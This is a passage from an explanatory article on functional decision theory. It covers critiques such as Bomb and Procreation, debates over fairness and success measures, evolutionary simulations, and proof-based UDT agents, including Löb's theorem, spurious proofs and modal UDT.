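5. Under FDT, she takes Left.
6. So FDT gives the wrong answer.

One objection to premise 2 is that nobody should be completely certain of such things. MacAskill replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

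Premise 5 depends on what the simulated agent saw, which the story doesn't specify and a commenter on MacAskill's essay asks about. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, the predictor ran the agent's function on a different input from the one the real agent faces. The real agent's output for "bomb in Left" then had no effect on the prediction, and she takes Right under UDT as well. The case is a problem for FDT only if the simulated agent saw the bomb. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, gives a reason to think so. If the predictor wrote the note before running the simulation, the note can't carry information about the result. To leave an informative note, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do on finding both the note and the bomb.

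On that reading, premise 5 holds for almost anyone. An agent who would take Left has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death and otherwise saves $100. That is a good bet unless she considers death worse than losing $100 trillion trillion, and people accept far greater risks when they drive across town to save a few dollars.

The AI researcher Abram Demski, who commented on drafts of the essay, rejects the remaining premise, premise 1. He thinks an agent should evaluate her options by the probabilities that held before she saw the evidence. The problem includes the predictor's error rate, so it also includes other ways things could have gone, and in nearly all of them the agent who would take Left does better. Demski compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and calls the bet irrational. If there were no predictor, only a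 choice between a bomb and a $100 fee, an FDT agent would pay the fee.

MacAskill replies with a choice of sandwiches. Suppose I used to think I preferred avocado to hummus, but I have now tasted both and prefer hummus. By my earlier beliefs avocado is the better choice, but I should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the plan "take whichever I turn out to like" does best by the earlier beliefs, and following it means choosing hummus. This is a good answer because it uses the same reasoning that led Dai's AI to 4/9. The comparison with the gambler is weaker, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take the other box.

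Guaranteed Payoffs also has a drawback. The hitchhiker in the city is certain of her payoffs too, so the principle implies that she should keep her $1,000 unless she cares about the driver or about keeping her word. Anyone who thinks a purely selfish hitchhiker should pay must therefore reject premise 1.

### The 2026 exchange

The dispute resumed in June 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The essay repeats the Bomb objection and adds a case in which everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy simulates you and wakes you only if he foresees that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. You wake up, and thirty years pass. Under FDT, you should cut off your leg, assuming you value being awake more than your leg.

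This case rules out one defence of FDT. In Bomb, someone who would take Left will almost certainly never see a bomb, so it is easy to think of her death as a freak accident. Here, nearly everyone who wakes up will go on to cut off a leg. But the case has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, with a leg in place of $1,000, so it makes the harm of following the plan more vivid without adding a new kind of objection.

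FDT's supporters often argue in conversation that the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking Left does her no harm and keeps the bomb out of the real box. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case the agent knows she isn't the simulation, and that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care what happened to the real person.

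The first reply is weaker than it seems, because if the agent can act on her knowledge that she is real, her function has different inputs in the simulation and in reality. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* notes that in Newcomb's problem, an agent who can tell the difference should take one box if she is simulated and both if she is real. In Bomb, such an agent would take Left in the simulation and Right in reality, so FDT would no longer lead to her death.

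The second reply is better. A commenter on MacAskill's essay had made a similar point in 2019, that an agent following UDT cares about how the whole world goes and can't give special weight to whichever copy is "me". The commenter thought this was acceptable for an AI, because nobody needs to build one with selfish values, but a problem for people, who plausibly have such values.

The July post was a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, and it recasts Bomb as a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's files and demand $100. Attacking a company that won't pay takes money and effort for no return, so he first predicts whether it will pay. If a company never pays, he almost always leaves it alone, but once in a trillion trillion times he predicts wrongly and it loses its files. The post describes that loss as a rare result of a policy worth having. Critics of FDT judge the one bad outcome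 while its defenders judge the policy, and the post concludes that the meaning of "rational" doesn't determine which of them is right.

### Good plans and rational acts

Schwarz, a critic of FDT, grants in *On Functional Decision Theory* that almost everyone who takes only one of the two transparent boxes ends up with $1,000,000, while most who take both leave with $1,000. He still thinks taking both is rational, because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one.

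MacAskill proposes keeping both judgements by evaluating acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own effects. It can then be best to be someone who refuses blackmail, since blackmailers will leave such people alone, and also best to pay once a threat has arrived. MacAskill sees no contradiction, because one judgement is about a character and the other is about an act. Demski responds that distinguishing these levels doesn't show that the best act should conflict with the best character or rule. He wants the best decision procedure to produce the best policy, and the best policy to consist of the best acts.

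Philosophers discussed this question before FDT. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines whether a rational agent can be resolute, that is, keep to a plan that goes against her present preferences. Some of the arguments she surveys hold that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. Others identify a beneficial way of deliberating and count acts as rational when they accord with it. FDT needs an argument of the second kind, because the agent in Bomb has reconsidered and knows what taking Left will do to her.

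### Reading the advice as commitment

Elias Schmied suggested a compromise in July 2026, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. Nearly everyone agrees that committing in advance can be worthwhile, so an agent could make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. She would then pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer, as under FDT, without having to believe that these acts are rational when the time comes. The theory would become a study of which commitments are worth making and would no longer compete with CDT and EDT.

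The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schmied's post, takes a similar view. He thinks CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational. In his view, Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act. He compares this to the conflict between judging each act by its consequences and judging the rules that people follow.

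In a comment on the same post, Dai objects to giving up the word "rational". He says it makes little sense to concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational before we have ruled out a better account, on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied presents the commitment view only as a starting point in the series *Decision theory and metaphysics*, and goes on to defend the metaphysical claims that Schmied thinks the full theory needs.

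A commenter whom Schmied addresses as Eliezer, presumably Yudkowsky, objects that the commitment would not match FDT if the agent starts out following CDT. Like the CDT agent that rewrites its code at 7 a.m., she would exempt predictions made before she committed. If the predictor in Bomb ran the simulation before then, the agent can still take Right. Schmied replies that this hardly matters in practice, because nobody has been predicting people closely enough to tell whether they would later make such a commitment or adopt FDT outright.

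## Whether these agents do better

The main argument for FDT is that its followers get more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares call this their primary case for the theory, and it doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions about bombs or boxes. It extends an older argument for one-boxing called "Why ain'cha rich?", which Schwarz summarizes as the observation that most one-boxers end up rich and most two-boxers comparatively poor. Yudkowsky and Soares add that any parent would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

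### Three ways of keeping score

Whether FDT agents do better depends on what one counts. One could compare only how well each theory's followers do from the situation they are already in. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that, by this measure, CDT agents do better than FDT agents in the cases Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. An agent already holding the blackmailer's letter loses less by paying, and an agent looking at two full boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both. EDT agents do as well as CDT agents here, since they make the same choices.

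One could also consider how the agent came to be in that situation. Yudkowsky and Soares propose measuring the average utility an agent would be expected to get if it faced the same dilemma repeatedly. With the transparent boxes and a 99% accurate predictor, an FDT agent averages $990,010 and a CDT agent $11,000. The trials must be separate, with nobody learning from earlier rounds. Otherwise even a CDT agent might take one box to build a reputation for doing so.

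Which agent an engineer should build to get the most utility over its lifetime depends on the world the agent will live in. Schwarz notes that if someone offers good options to CDT agents and bad ones to FDT agents, the engineer should not build an FDT agent. MacAskill makes a similar point about the daughter in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. If he knew what was in the opaque box and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT, since she would then take both boxes. He adds that the best procedure for a real brain would be a set of rough rules, because nobody could constantly do the calculations that CDT, EDT or FDT requires.

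| What one measures | Which theory does best |
|---|---|
| Utility in the situation the agent is now in | CDT, with EDT level when the agent can see everything relevant |
| Average utility over the situations the agent's disposition leads to | FDT, if the predictions depend on the agent's decision function |
| Utility to a designer choosing an agent | Whichever suits the environment |

Yudkowsky and Soares need average utility to be a test of rational choice, not just of useful dispositions. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population than purely selfish CDT agents. But he would prefer to test a theory on a wide range of decision problems without asking how the agent came to face them. He admits that he can't prove his test is better. Yudkowsky and Soares can't prove that theirs is better either. Anyone who scores agents by their average utility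 has already decided to give them credit for a prediction they can no longer affect, so choosing a measure is about as hard as choosing a theory.

### Fair problems

Even when judged by average utility, FDT doesn't do best in every problem. A mind reader might give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT and nothing to anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

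They have no formal definition of fairness, and one of their own examples shows why it is hard to find one. Suppose I have a copy of an FDT agent called Fiona, and I punish anyone who does the same thing as the copy. For instance, the players might choose between two buttons. If the copy presses the left button, a CDT agent called Carl can avoid punishment by pressing the right one. Fiona can't, because her copy presses whichever button she does. The punishment depends only on which button a player presses, so the game seems to meet the informal definition, yet it is obviously unfair to her.

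Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare Fiona's result with Carl's result in a matching game, where he has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they don't know how to construct the matching game for an arbitrary problem, or whether one always exists.

Schwarz objects that the word "depends" already favours FDT. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

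In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge, which he considers no less fair than the original. The agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque one. A demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she worked out that the agent would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon is right, people who would two-box in the ordinary problem get $1,001,000 and people who would one-box get $1,000.

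Yudkowsky and Soares would call Newcomb's Revenge unfair because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. The two problems do differ, since an agent can get the million in the ordinary problem by being someone who takes one box there, while nothing she would do in Newcomb's Revenge affects what the demon does. But a designer who cares only about total winnings has no reason to care about this difference.

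Defenders of FDT also have a better reply than calling the case unfair. Suppose both predictors are 99% accurate, and an agent thinks she is equally likely to face either problem. Her expected payoff is $500,500 if she would take one box in the ordinary problem and $501,000 if she would take both. Under FDT she doesn't condition on which problem she is in, so she takes both boxes. She loses out on average only if she overestimated how common such demons are.

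### Demski's exact setting

This reply measures success by the agent's prior beliefs. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski says that this is the measure by which UDT is optimal, and that the claim holds exactly for single-player extensive-form games.

Such a game is a tree. At some points chance determines the next branch, with known probabilities, and at others the player chooses it. Points that the player can't tell apart form a single information set, and a policy assigns one act to each set. Every path through the tree ends in a payoff, so each policy has a definite expected utility at the start. An agent following UDT picks the policy with the highest expected utility. No other agent can do better in expectation, because a player affects the game only through its policy. The tree also can't represent a reward for using a particular decision theory, so fairness doesn't need a separate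 definition.

We can draw the transparent-box problem this way if a player who sees two full boxes chooses twice, once as the predictor's model and once in reality, without knowing which choice is which. She follows the same policy and so acts the same way both times, and the forecast is randomly wrong 1% of the time. The best policy is then to take one box when both are full and both boxes when box B is empty.

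Demski acknowledges that this leaves out games with several players and uncertainty about the results of computations. According to Demski, the FDT paper concentrated on the second, where it is unclear what expected utility by the prior means. The best policy also depends on how the tree is drawn. A causal theorist could draw the forecast as a chance event that the player's policy doesn't affect, and two-boxing would then be the best policy. The claim of optimality is therefore precise only after someone has decided what depends on the agent.

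Demski also proposes that anyone who poses a decision problem as a thought experiment should give a well-defined way of putting agents into it. This rule is useful for examining Schwarz's best-known counterexample.

### Procreation

In a case adapted from Schwarz, a woman is deciding whether to have a child. She is certain that having one would make her life miserable, but she highly values existing, even if she is miserable. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If she follows FDT, she reasons that there is a significant chance she would never have been born if FDT advised against having children. So she has a child and is miserable. A woman in her position who follows CDT reasons that nothing she does now can affect whether she was born, so she stays childless and happy.

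Suppose a happy life is worth 10, a miserable one 8, and never existing 0 (the numbers are invented). Let *r* be the probability that her father's choice depended on the same output as hers. Under FDT, having a child is worth 8 and not having one is worth (1 − *r*) × 10, so she has a child if *r* is above 20%.

Some commenters on Schwarz's post argue that the story is impossible. If the existence of the woman's father also depended on FDT's advice, then so did his father's, and so on back to an ancestor whose existence did not depend on it. That ancestor would have had no reason to choose misery, so the family would have ended there. Schwarz answers that the woman only has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice, and her evidence can be misleading.

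A more common reply is that the case is unfair. Heighn argues in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that Procreation punishes people for following FDT, not for what they decide. The CDT agent can decline to have a child and still exist, because her father followed a different theory, but the FDT agent can't. A fairer comparison would give each woman a father who follows her own theory. FDT agents would then live miserably, and most CDT agents would never be born.

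The blogger omnizoid said that FDT agents could do better by following CDT. Heighn replied that following CDT was not one of the options, since the choice was whether to have a child. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid agrees that this is the choice but says that people who take the causal theorist's advice are still happy, while people who take Heighn's are miserable.

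The two of them vary different things. If we switched only this woman from FDT to CDT, her father's choice would stay the same and she would be happier. FDT has the advantage only if we switch the whole family together. As Schwarz himself points out, an FDT agent considers what would follow if FDT gave everyone different advice, not only what follows from her own disposition. This is a problem for the argument from success. To count Procreation as a win, Yudkowsky and Soares have to average over worlds in which everyone who shares her decision function also chooses differently, not just over the situations that her own disposition leads to. It is less obvious why she should care about the first average.

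### Right acts and good procedures

MacAskill thinks the argument from success addresses a different question than CDT and EDT do. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, the standard for judging an act, from a decision procedure, the method someone uses to choose. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will probably lose. She does better with rules such as not bringing her queen out too early.

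MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would give an agent the most utility over its lifetime, and then call an act rational if it follows from that procedure, whereas CDT and EDT judge acts directly. If he is right, a causal theorist can accept FDT as a procedure without giving up anything, which is close to Easwaran's view.

Heighn argues that asking what kind of agent to be amounts to asking what to do, because the only way to do something is to have a decision procedure that does it. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who takes one box does have a procedure that outputs "one box", yet having that procedure and taking the box can have different effects. The procedure may have led a predictor to fill the box yesterday, but taking the box today did not, unless we already accept the functional theorist's account of what depends on an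 act.

### A causal agent with different goals

Schwarz also doubts that a designer would need FDT to get its benefits. Agents who refuse blackmail and cooperate with their twins may have had an advantage during evolution, but a CDT agent will do both if it wants the right things.

In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose one clone cares about the other's years in prison as much as her own. If the other stays silent, her own silence leads to two years in total and confessing leads to ten. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so she stays silent under CDT. Likewise, someone who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and a blackmailer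 who knows this will leave him alone. Schwarz says that if he wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise.

One commenter objects that this gives up the distinction between goals and strategies, so we could no longer test a decision theory by how well it serves a given set of goals. The objection is fair if we want to know what a selfish agent should do, but it doesn't support the argument from design, because an engineer can choose the goals as well as the theory.

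However, concern for others makes an agent cooperate less selectively than FDT does. Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A CDT agent who cares equally about both players cooperates even with someone who is sure to defect, because the total is then 3 instead of 2, though she gets nothing herself. A selfish FDT agent cooperates with her twin but defects against an opponent who is sure to defect.

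### Which theories endorse themselves

Another way to compare theories is to ask whether an agent following one would choose to keep it. This needs no neutral measure, since the agent judges its theory by that theory's own standard.

CDT fails this test. Yudkowsky's agent that rewrites its code at 7 a.m. prepares only for predictions that others have yet to make, and Soares and Fallenstein work out the same problem for copies. In their example, a CDT agent can modify itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, both copies can modify themselves at time 3, and they play a prisoner's dilemma at time 4. At time 1, the agent will make itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. But if it misses that chance, it won't modify itself at time 3, because by then the change would not affect the other copy. The agent has the same goals at both times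 but works out what would happen in a different way.

A CDT agent that foresees this can adopt a rule at time 1 to act from then on as it would have wanted at time 1. But it will still take both boxes if the predictor made her forecast before time 1.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that the exception matters because anyone with the agent's original source code can put the agent into a problem that began in its past. In their retro blackmail case, a researcher uses a copy of that code to predict whether the agent would pay $100 million to stop a virus that would cost it $150 million. The agent can still modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, but it doesn't, because its choice can't affect what the researcher's copy would do. If it is certain that the copy would leave itself unmodified, it will even pay up to $49 million to avoid being changed into an agent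 that refuses.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT is, as far as they know, stable in fair problems. An FDT agent who has received the blackmailer's letter doesn't wish she could temporarily switch to CDT, because she supposes that a decision function that made such switches would attract more blackmail.

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* gives a counterexample to the formula as printed. Someone clones an agent, then randomly makes one clone a guard and the other an inmate, and tells each her role. They play a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

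| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

Under the printed formula, the guard sets her function's output for the input "guard". The inmate's act depends on the output for "inmate", which is a separate node, so the guard holds it fixed and defects. The inmate defects for the same reason. Before learning her role, each clone can expect −0.5 from this, compared with 3.5 from a policy of cooperating in either role. An agent who knew in advance that she would face this problem would therefore not choose to follow the printed formula. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, and this version solves the problem, as the post now acknowledges.

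An agent that endorses its own decision rule has no reason to spend resources replacing it, which is an advantage if the agent can rewrite itself. Self-endorsement is weaker evidence about which acts are rational. Schwarz is sympathetic to the idea that ideally rational agents need the ability to bind themselves. But on his view, an agent who has bound herself no longer decides anything when she reaches the boxes. She carries out a plan, so a rational agent may take one box without ever rationally deciding to.

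### An evolutionary test

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tried to settle the question by simulation. Agents play a game many times. Those with high scores tend to reproduce, and those with low scores tend to die. In each generation, 1% of the population reproduces, 1% dies, and 0.1% mutates to a random type.

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma among 10,000 agents. Two cooperators get 7 each, and two defectors get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population has equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors, who stand in for CDT. Before choosing, each player receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate if the signal is "FDT" and defect otherwise. In the first generation they average 6.8, compared with 6.1 for unconditional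 defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators, and they later dominate the population.

The result depends on how well agents can recognize one another. An FDT agent gains 3 by cooperating if her opponent is also an FDT agent and received the same signal, and loses 3 otherwise, so she cooperates only when the probability of gaining is above one half. Once the unconditional cooperators have died out and the other two groups are equal in size, that probability is about 0.45 if the signal is 60% accurate and 0.51 if it is 65% accurate. This matches the simulations, in which FDT had no advantage at 60% or below and eventually won at about 65%.

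Topper also started with a large CDT majority. FDT still took over, which Topper interprets as evidence that CDT is vulnerable to invasion. But without mutation, the ratio of CDT to FDT agents stayed at around nine to one. Mutation assigns types at random, so over 1,500 generations it pushes the groups towards equal size however well they perform. The takeover is therefore only weak evidence that a few FDT agents could spread by performing better.

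In the second game, each agent faces the transparent boxes alone, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a 99% accurate predictor. FDT agents can expect 9,910 per round and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT spreads quickly. When Topper chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated in three of the first six runs.

In the third game, everyone picks a number between 0 and 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. With equal numbers of random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents, the CDT agents guess 23.68 in the first round and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. However, Topper programmed the CDT agents to leave other CDT agents out of their estimate of the average, and concedes that this makes their behaviour rather shallow. CDT doesn't require this, since an agent can predict people she can't influence.

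The assumptions largely determine the results of the other two games as well. Agents reproduce according to their average score over many encounters, the measure that favours FDT, and the signals and predictions track what the agents will do. A causal theorist would expect one-boxers to spread under those conditions. Topper also leaves out the most interesting competitors. EDT agents would do as well as FDT agents in the prisoner's dilemma if they treated their own choices as evidence about players of the same type. So would agents with no decision theory who cooperated whenever the signal showed that the other player was of their own type. There are also no CDT agents of the kind Schwarz would build, who care what happens to the other player.

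## How an algorithm can reason about its own output

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that an agent can reason about the output of the algorithm it is running. In the FDT formula, the agent's model contains a variable for the result of applying FDT to that same model. Self-description of this kind is easy, although it sounds circular. An agent runs into difficulty when it uses what it knows about itself to work out what would happen if it acted differently.

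### Programs that contain their own description

A program can't hold a complete quotation of its own text, because the quotation would have to contain a smaller quotation, and so on forever. But it can hold instructions for rebuilding the text. This Python program prints itself exactly:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with a quotation of the template, and the result is the text of the whole program. Programmers call this trick quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

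A program can do other things with its text besides printing it. Let Q be any program that takes two inputs. Kleene's second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, guarantees that there is a program *e* such that, for every input *y*,

e(y) = Q(e, y)

In other words, *e* behaves as Q would if given the source code of *e*. Any program can therefore include the step "let *x* be my own source code". The diagonal lemma is the matching tool for sentences in logic. For any property that the language of arithmetic can express, it gives a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has the property.

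An agent that knows its source code can't always predict its output by running the code, since a program A() that starts by running A() never finishes. But the agent can use the expression "A()" without evaluating it, as a student uses *x* before solving for it. If U() is a program for the agent's world, the agent can read U()'s code and conclude, for example, that if A() = 5, then U() = 5.

### An agent that acts on proofs

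This kind of reasoning could fill a gap in TDT and FDT, which both need a graph that nobody has a general method for drawing. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent could do without the graph by searching for proofs about its world. If the world contains a copy of A(), or a predictor who reasons about A(), then a proof of what follows from "A() = 5" has to take that into account, however well hidden the copy is.

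Vladimir Slepnev gave a precise model of such an agent in 2011. The agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = *a*, then U() = *u*" and takes the act with the highest *u*. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can express claims about what a program returns and what PA can prove.

The "if" in these sentences is the material conditional, so a sentence of this form is true whenever its first part is false. For example, "If 2 + 2 = 5, then U() = 0" is true whatever the value of U().

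Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show what can go wrong with an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The world pays out whatever the agent takes:

```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5:  return 5

def A():
    search for proofs, up to some length, of
        "(A() = 5 -> U() = x) and (A() = 10 -> U() = y)"
        for x and y in {0, 5, 10}
    if a proof turns up with x > y: return 5
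    else: return 10
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that taking the $5 is better. If it searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though one would expect no such proof to exist.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "PA proves P". If PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P:

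□(□P → P) → □P

This is surprising, because anyone who trusts PA will accept "if P is provable, then P" for every sentence P. According to the theorem, PA can prove this only for sentences it already proves. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. When P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, "if P is provable, then P" amounts to saying that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

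The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same sort of self-reference as the self-printing program. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose PA proves □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then so is the equivalent sentence "if L is provable, then P".
2. If L is provable, PA can check the proof, so "L is provable" is provable too.
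3. From these two provable sentences, P follows, so P is provable.
4. By assumption, if P is provable, then P. So if L is provable, then P.
5. That conclusion is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L.
6. So L is provable, and by step 4, P.

### A valid proof that the $10 is worth nothing

Now let P be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
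2. Then the agent's search finds a proof with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. The world therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. Since A() is not 10, the second half is true as well, because its first part is false.
5. So P is true.
6. PA can carry out steps 1 to 5 by reading the two programs. So PA proves "if P is provable, then P".
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
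8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Everything PA has proved is true. It also proves that if A() = 10, then U() = 10, since the code of U() returns 10 in that case. Both conditionals about the $10 are true because the agent doesn't take it. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P spurious. The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that the $10 has low value, and it can prove this only because it takes the $5. More thinking doesn't help, since the agent's conclusion is logically correct. Its mistake is using a material conditional to answer "what would happen if I took the $10?"

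### Search order and proof length

The derivation assumes that the agent searches far enough to reach the proof of P, and that PA can verify this. It also depends on how the agent uses the proofs it finds. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by having their agent take the $5 when it finds a certain proof and the $10 by default. If the agent instead looked for any proof about what both acts pay, shortest first, and took the better act, it would soon prove from U() that the $10 pays 10, and take it. But if someone rewrote U() to do the same thing in a way that was harder to analyse, the proof that the $10 pays 10 would get longer while the spurious proof would not get much longer, so the agent might find the spurious one first.

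In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out exactly when the error occurs for one class of agents with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether a given sentence is provable. For each act, the agent tries the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove the act would yield. Because the agent knows this order, it can infer from the existence of a proof that it would record that proof. Without such knowledge, the spurious argument can't work in general. If it did, PA would also prove, by a parallel argument, that the agent takes the $10, and so would be inconsistent.

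Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that, ties aside, the agent choosing between the two bills takes the $5 if the first utility it tries for the $10 is lower than both 5 and the first utility it tries for the $5. For example, it takes the $5 if it starts with 0 for the $10 bill and 5 for the $5 bill, but it takes the $10 if it starts with 10 for the $10 bill.

An agent could also let someone else search for proofs and only check the result. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious searcher can ignore the genuine proofs and give the agent a spurious one. The agent's willingness to act on that proof helps make the proof's conclusion true, so the proof passes the check.

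### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov proposed the first repair. Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some act, and if it can, it takes that act at once.

To see why the rule blocks the spurious proof, suppose PA proved that if A() = 10, then U() = 0. PA also proves that if A() = 10, then U() = 10, so it would prove that A() is not 10. The agent would find this proof, apply the rule and take the $10, which would make PA's conclusion false. If everything PA proves is true, then no such spurious proof exists. The agent therefore never applies the rule, and it takes the $10 because that is the larger payoff.

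People call this "playing chicken with the universe", because the agent threatens to do the opposite of whatever anyone proves about it. Benson-Tilsen shows that agents with a known search order can't avoid something like it. If the agent knows only which acts and utilities are possible, the only order that guarantees the best result starts with the highest possible utility for every act (or with an impossible "infinite" one). This has the same effect as Nesov's rule, because an agent that could prove it wouldn't take an act would record the highest utility for that act.

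Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with this solution. The agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and it might delete the rule if it could edit its code. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any act with probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, this may give the unwanted acts only an infinitesimal probability.

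### Searching from the best outcome down

Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based version of UDT avoids the spurious proof without a separate rule. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it checks whether any of its options provably leads to that outcome, and it takes the first option that does.

With the two bills, the algorithm first looks for an action that it can prove yields 10. It can prove this about taking the $5 only if it can prove that it won't take the $5, since U() would otherwise return 5. But if it proved that taking the $5 yields 10, it would take the $5, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So it finds no such proof. It moves on to the $10, proves from the code of U() that taking it yields 10, and takes it.

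The same search handles the retro blackmail case, in which a researcher uses a copy of the agent's original code to predict whether it will pay. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. An agent that pays gets blackmailed, so there is no proof that paying leads to 0. If A() returns "refuse", the researcher's copy does too, and the virus never appears. The agent finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, without being told where its copy is, and refuses.

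This protection works only when the agent reasons about itself. Suppose we use the procedure to judge a program that always returns "Low", although "Medium" and "High" would give better outcomes. PA proves that the program doesn't return "Medium", so it also proves that if the program returned "Medium", it would get the best outcome, or any other outcome. The procedure may then recommend "Medium", though "High" is better. So it doesn't give a general account of what would happen if an algorithm returned something else.

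The agent can also do badly because it predicts too well. In a game of Slepnev's, a human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human reasons that the agent will predict any choice perfectly, and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

### Modal UDT

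Provability logic simplifies proofs about programs that search for proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes it as a modal logic for investigating what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability. Its formulas leave out numbers and use only whole sentences, logical connectives and the provability operator □.

Let *t* stand for "the agent takes the $10" and *w* for "the world pays 10". A simple agent takes the $10 just in case it can prove that doing so pays 10:

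- t ↔ □(t → w)
- w ↔ t

Substituting the second line into the first gives t ↔ □(t → t). Since "if *t*, then *t*" is trivially provable, *t* is true, and the agent takes the $10. The definition of *t* refers to *t* itself but still determines what the agent does. More generally, if the claims about an agent's acts appear only inside boxes, such equations have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, and a computer can find it.

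Modal UDT is the agent that searches from the best outcome down, written in this logic. A decision problem is fair, in a formal sense, if its outcome provably depends only on which act the agent takes. The strongest result about modal UDT is that, for each fair problem, adding a suitable true axiom to its proof system makes it do as well as any agent could.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a simple reason for modal UDT's optimality. Suppose modal UDT can prove that some other agent takes act *i* and gets outcome *j*. Since only the act matters, modal UDT can also prove that if it takes *i*, it will get *j*. It searches from the best outcome down, so it either takes *i* or stops earlier at an outcome at least as good. It needs only one extra axiom, a strong enough statement that arithmetic is consistent, and the result should also hold for agents that play chicken.

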